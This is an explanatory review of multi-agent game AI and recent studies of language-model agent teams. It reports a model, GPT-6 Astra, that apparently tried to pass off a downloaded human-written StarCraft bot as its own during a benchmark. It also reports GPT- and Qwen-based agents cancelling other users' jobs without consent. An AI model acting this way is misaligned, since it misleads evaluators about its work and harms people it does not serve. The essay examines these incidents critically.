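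OpenAI Five was restricted to 17 heroes. When the researchers trained with 80, early progress was only about 20 per cent slower, so they suggest that a full-scale agent might need only about 20 per cent more training. That would largely answer the objection that OpenAI Five played a reduced game. But they also warn that the slowdown could get worse later in training, and they did not do the full run needed to find out.

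Some of the OpenAI Five team's decisions would be hard to repeat even with enough money. Around the time of The International, the team was changing the learning rate by hand under time pressure. Berner and colleagues plot these changes in an appendix called "Bloopers" and recommend leaving such choices to automated systems.

The cost of training also rules out some of the best tests of cooperation. Cross-play needs several separately trained agents, but OpenAI had only two finished Dota 2 networks, OpenAI Five and Rerun, and reported only how they did against each other. A team with some heroes controlled by each network would have provided at least a small cross-play test.

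### What each project released

| System | Game software | Other material available |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Open code from OpenAI | A much faster version by Shacklett and colleagues |
| Capture the flag | Open code in DeepMind Lab | A detailed description of the training |
| OpenAI Five | Valve's closed program, with an interface for bots | Replays of its matches; the reward weights, settings and network design |
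| AlphaStar | Blizzard's closed program, under licence | Human replays, AlphaStar's Battle.net games, pseudocode and network details |
| Hanabi | Open code from Bard and colleagues | Trained SAD agents; 3,079 human games from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge |

AlphaStar's release is the more useful of the two for commercial games, but it describes the algorithm in pseudocode, which does not run, so other groups still had to write and debug their own league. Four of the researchers also filed a provisional patent application on the paper's contents.

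Vinyals and colleagues do not list AlphaStar's trained networks among the materials they released, and Berner and colleagues offer replays of OpenAI Five but not the network. Outsiders can watch what these agents did but can't test them in new situations, for example by changing a teammate's behaviour to see whether OpenAI Five's heroes respond, or by training an opponent to look for AlphaStar's remaining weaknesses. The researchers who found KataGo's flaw could download the program and train against it. Outsiders can't do this with AlphaStar, so the fact that nobody has reported a similar flaw is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

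### What the researchers got in return

The commercial games came with large communities of experienced players, which neither project could have built itself. Between 2013 and 2019, Dota 2 averaged 500,000 to a million concurrent players, and the prize money at its 2019 championship exceeded $35 million. OpenAI could therefore test its agent against people who had played for years and had a strong incentive to play well. Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players from 225 countries for taking part in the OpenAI Five Arena.

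Blizzard's players were just as valuable to DeepMind. Most of those on Battle.net agreed to take part in the experiment. AlphaStar also depended heavily on recorded human games, so the same system would have been much harder to train on a new game without a community of players.

Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) argued that it is crucial to test agents in games that were not designed for AI research and that people play well. OpenAI gave up part of this advantage by choosing the heroes and leaving out some items, but independent players still found weaknesses the researchers had missed, such as OpenAI Five's trouble with split-pushing.

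These benefits are greatest when researchers want to compare agents with human experts. They matter less in studies of how agents form conventions or respond to a change in a teammate, where researchers need to repeat training many times and control what the agents encounter.

### Open games and faster simulators

The Hanabi Learning Environment avoids most of these problems because Hanabi's rules are short enough to reproduce exactly. Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so researchers who want a strategy game they can control have usually written a simpler one.

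*Gym-μRTS* uses a small open strategy game. Its best agent trained for about 60 hours on a machine with one graphics processor and, on a single map, beat every past competition bot it was tested against. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning: Mere Mortal Edition* describes training an agent for a small strategy game within hours on one graphics processor. Its author says researchers had rarely followed up the Dota 2 and StarCraft II projects because of their cost.

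More recent work has reached superhuman play with modest computing resources. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent in seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a partly hidden grid. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first of these players had 256 games in which to find a weakness, whereas teams in the OpenAI Five Arena played an average of 2.3 games.

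Straka and Schmid's simulator runs entirely on a graphics processor and produces over 40 million frames a second. The project's online walkthrough, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, reports a 10,000-fold speed-up of the simulator and 260 billion time steps of training. In a shorter account of the work, they say they dropped human imitation, shaped rewards and populations. They released the simulator, which also supports two-against-two games, so other researchers could use it to study teamwork.

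The price has fallen in board games too. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) spent a few thousand dollars on a system that plays Stratego, a war game with hidden pieces, at a vastly superhuman level (*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*). Earlier attempts had cost millions without matching the best human players.

Researchers can also avoid running a slow program during training by using offline learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded games instead of playing. *SC2EGSet* (Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2022) provides StarCraft II tournament games both as raw replays and as processed data, which spares other researchers much of the work of extracting the data. AlphaStar's imitation networks show that learning from records can work well. But records can't show how an opponent would have answered a move that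 nobody made, so testing a new strategy still requires the game.

### The Warcraft III agent

In October 2026, Reddit user ToraxXx shared an agent they had trained on a single desktop computer to play Warcraft III, an older Blizzard strategy game. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the agent won 90 per cent of its matches against the game's "insane" computer opponent, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

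Voss describes the training as self-play, but says that the program kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games. The agent therefore seems to have trained against the same opponent it was later tested on, and it may have learned that opponent's particular habits, as agents did in SMAC. Voss gives no results against people, and no number of games, maps or races. Beating a built-in bot can be weak evidence of skill. An AlphaStar imitation network nearly always beat Blizzard's Elite bot, yet about one ranked player in six was better than these networks on average.

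Voss attributes the low cost largely to giving the agent numbers instead of pictures, but OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also received game data, so that can't explain the difference. A faster simulation and the much easier goal are more likely reasons. ToraxXx mentioned work on speeding up the game, possibly with the help of AI coding agents, but did not fully describe the tools. The project is an encouraging sign of what one person can attempt, though it does not replicate AlphaStar at low cost.

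### What a small laboratory can reproduce

Hanabi is the easiest of the five to study on a small budget. Cui and colleagues trained all five levels of their agent in 24 hours, so a laboratory can train several independent agents and test them in cross-play. Hide-and-seek is probably also affordable, if Shacklett and colleagues' estimate of a day and a half on one GPU is right.

Capture the flag is harder to reproduce, even with open software. Training thirty agents for 450,000 games each, with four players per game, takes about 3.4 million games, or 32 years of game time. The simulator must also render each player's view separately. A smaller population on simpler maps would be more practical and enough to test whether agents respond to their teammates.

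A small group can work on StarCraft II by training agents to imitate human replays or to fight as teams in SMAC's short battles. Training a full league of agents, as AlphaStar did, still takes a lot of computing power. *Gym-μRTS* reports that even attempts to reduce AlphaStar's computation needed thousands of processors.

Most laboratories still cannot repeat OpenAI Five, and the main obstacle is now producing the games rather than training the network. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of optimisation. Eight modern graphics processors could do that work in about 47 days if each sustained 0.4 petaflop/s, which is optimistic but plausible. The laboratory would still have to generate the training games in Dota 2, which OpenAI found most efficient to run at half speed.

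AI agents may eventually remove that obstacle by writing the simulator. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes language-model agents that developed a program that rivals top human players at Hearthstone Battlegrounds, another commercial game. No earlier simulator had reproduced the full live game. One left out the heroes, and others covered only the combat. A fast copy of Dota 2 would be a much larger job, and researchers would have to check it against Valve's program after every update.

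## Do skills and findings from these games carry over to other settings?

Cheaper simulators make these experiments easier to repeat, but most of the researchers also hoped their work would be useful outside games. A trained agent's skills might carry over to a new task. The training methods might work on other problems, even if each new network has to be trained from scratch. The findings about cooperation might also apply to other groups of agents, such as the teams of language models that now write software.

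### Five tests of hide-and-seek skills

Baker and colleagues tested whether what their agents learned in hide-and-seek helped them with other tasks. They reset the last layer of the trained networks and then trained the networks further on new tasks. For comparison, they did the same with agents that had first trained on a curiosity reward and with agents that started from random networks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
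|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
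| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as a random start, but slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the ability to put a box in place was entangled with everything else the network did in hide-and-seek, so further training could not easily separate it. Where the earlier training did help, they suspect the agents reused general ways of representing objects rather than the skills themselves.

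A hider builds a shelter with itself inside, often against a wall, and may have learned more slowly because it had to unlearn that habit before it could enclose a cylinder. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' and compatible with theirs.

The researchers also tested agents from different stages of hide-and-seek training. Later agents did better on tasks that require memory and navigation, but they were no better at building with boxes, even though they had learned more elaborate ways of using boxes in the game.

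All five tests took place in the same simulated world, with the same bodies, senses and types of object. All of these would be different for a real robot, so the small gains here give little reason to expect the skills to transfer to one.

### Methods that found other uses

OpenAI built a training system called Rapid for its Dota 2 agents, then used it for hide-and-seek and for a robotic hand that learned to turn a block in its fingers. The hand was trained in a separate simulation and reused nothing from the Dota networks. It also had no opponent, so its success is evidence for large-scale reinforcement learning in general but provides little evidence about self-play.

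Researchers have also reused the games' software. *LLM-PySC2* gives language models the full set of actions in PySC2, DeepMind's interface to StarCraft II, and tests them on both SMAC's team battles and new ones. It sends the agents' requests to the models in parallel, so larger teams don't wait longer for decisions.

Some researchers train language models by self-play in games, hoping that the models will reason better at other tasks. A higher mathematics score afterwards would be weak evidence by itself that games improve reasoning, because the model may only have learned to present its answers in the form a test expects, which other kinds of training can also teach. A fair comparison would give a second model the same amount of training on something other than games.

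### Language models that write StarCraft bots

StarCraft is also used to test programming. In StarSkirmish, a language model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays StarCraft: Brood War, an expansion of the 1998 game. The model can play practice games and revise its code. In the first version of the test, which McPheeters published in September 2026 (*StarSkirmish Bench*), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place.

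*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reported new results on 15 October. Astra was now clearly ahead, but its bots won only 7 per cent of their games (about 19 of 270) against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, the three strongest human-written bots.

The overall scores look better than this, at 37 to 39 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but three of the 13 opponents were demonstration bots whose code the models could read. If the models' bots always beat those three, they won only about 18 to 21 per cent of their games against the ten competitive human-written bots.

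The one-hour limit probably limited the models' performance, as McPheeters acknowledges, but the conditions were easier than in tournaments for human-written bots, with only three maps and one race. The results show what a general-purpose model can program in an hour. They don't mean that AI has become worse at StarCraft since AlphaStar, which trained for 44 days on that game alone.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra started playing them early, while it was still losing. AlphaStar's matchmaking also favoured difficult opponents, so the same approach may help here. But McPheeters compared only nine models, and the models that were better at programming may also have been better at choosing how to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

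Language models struggle to play the game directly. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches and found that no model got beyond beginner level. Astra won all 18 of its games at the highest effort setting he used, taking about 13 actions a minute, whereas AlphaStar averaged at least 200 in StarCraft II. Older models often played as if the game were turn-based and lost while they were still reasoning.

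### The substituted bot

On 2 October 2026, Astra played a StarSkirmish match against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Kicevski (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that Astra was struggling when it downloaded Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own bot. McPheeters, who runs the competition, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

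Accounts of what happened next are hard to reconcile. According to *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, McPheeters said a few hours later that the restored entry could beat top-level bots. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post he wrote two days after the match, asking whether Astra could avoid "going 0 — 1000". Two hours later he added, "The answer was no." Neither account names the opponents, so these may have been different games. The October benchmark is better evidence of Astra's ability. The models had no internet access during it, so they could not download a rival bot.

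The hide-and-seek seekers that rode on boxes also found a way to win that the designers did not intend. But they had only a reward to guide them, whereas Astra was told in words to build a bot. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, calls the substitution cheating. That seems fair if the instructions ruled out finished bots, but the news accounts do not give the exact instructions, and programmers often reuse other people's code legitimately. A single incident also can't show how often a model would do this.

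### Teams with one goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams of copies of the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

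Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445, but the budget covers treating only 14. No program could catch that many and stay within budget, so the agents had to choose between the two.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not send each other messages. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weaker models it was 5 points or less.

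Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in a team neglect a danger they would deal with if they were working alone. The programmers tended to work only on their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. When the researchers accounted statistically for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4.

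That percentage may be too high, because the behaviours were recorded by another Claude model that read the transcripts already knowing how each run had ended. The researchers told it to base every judgement on a quotation, but knowing the result could still have influenced it. The explanation also worked less well in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to weigh page views against misinformation. In that task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

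Experiments that change how the team works provide better evidence. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety and gave everyone a written safety specification. Teams organized this way did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task, and nearly as well on the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The capture-the-flag study did not include this kind of experiment.

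Selfish agents also left work undone in the Melting Pot game Clean Up, because cleaning the river earned them nothing. The programmers, however, gained nothing by ignoring a dangerous program. Each had received one part of the job, and language models learn to follow instructions closely. Sharing the reward helped in Clean Up, but it would probably not help the programmers, because they already had a common goal.

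The study also suggests that a team's behaviour on one test may not predict its behaviour on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender task.

### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users want different things from a shared resource. It compared a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each person has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages. This is similar to the difference between AlphaStar's single controller and SMAC's separate agents, except that SMAC's agents all share the same goal.

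The table gives results from three of the four settings. In the first two, the score is a percentage of the best possible value. In the third, the clinic, it is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

| Shared resource | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Separate agents, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Separate agents, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
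| Allowance of AI use for researchers' jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the first setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams also had different jobs, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' scores at every size.

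Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A group can therefore score well even when some of the people involved have a bad experience, as in Tencent's experiments with human teammates.

The clinic results support the explanation that OpenAI Five's heroes managed without messages because they had almost identical observations. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams scored 81 per cent when their agents could not message each other and 70 per cent when they could. The agents without messages could still read the same calendar and patient notes. In the first setting, which had no shared notes, teams that could not send messages reached only 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5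 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

### When every agent makes the same choice

In Dota 2, five copies of one network often needed to pick the same target. But agents that share limited capacity may need to make different choices, which is hard for copies that receive the same information.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that other drivers might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road, presumably because each expected the others to take the other one. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In groups of 15 agents and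 five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar failure with nine jobs and two places to send them: place A, which could complete six jobs, and place B, which could complete two. When agents based on a model called Sol all saw the same record of an earlier success, they chose A in all 24 runs, leaving B unused.

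One possible remedy is to give each agent a private random number and tell it to choose B if the number is below 0.22, about two-ninths. If nine agents each had one job and all the others chose A, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average instead of six.

Each copy of OpenAI Five received a description of its own hero, which distinguished it from the others, and the copies had months of training to learn different roles. Language-model agents often have neither in a new situation, so they may need someone to assign them roles or supply randomness so they act differently.

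### What changes when agents can talk

Messages can fail in ways that the games didn't test. In the fourth setting that Paliskara and colleagues studied, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47 to 67 per cent, the request reached the text that the model was working from before the order went in. The order matched the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when this happened, and 19 to 36 per cent when it didn't.

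The researchers then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed runs with this block, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without it. The improvement without the block probably came from chance, since the same agents can act differently on a second attempt.

Agents based on Claude models also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of these runs, though Paliskara and colleagues did not show that this caused the poor results. Hanabi agents can misunderstand a hint, but the rules don't let them give a false one, and the capture-the-flag agents could not send messages.

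Language also makes some problems much easier to fix. Hanabi agents needed millions of interactions to adapt to a new partner. In the clinic, three written instructions raised the separate agents' success from 71 to 95 per cent with Opus 5, and from 65 to 92 per cent with Sonnet 5. The instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call.

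With those instructions, both teams did better than the coordinator had done without them, though the instructions might have helped the coordinator too. But the same researchers gave all the clinic's agents the same instructions. When agents from different companies use a shared calendar or code repository, there may be nobody who can instruct them all.
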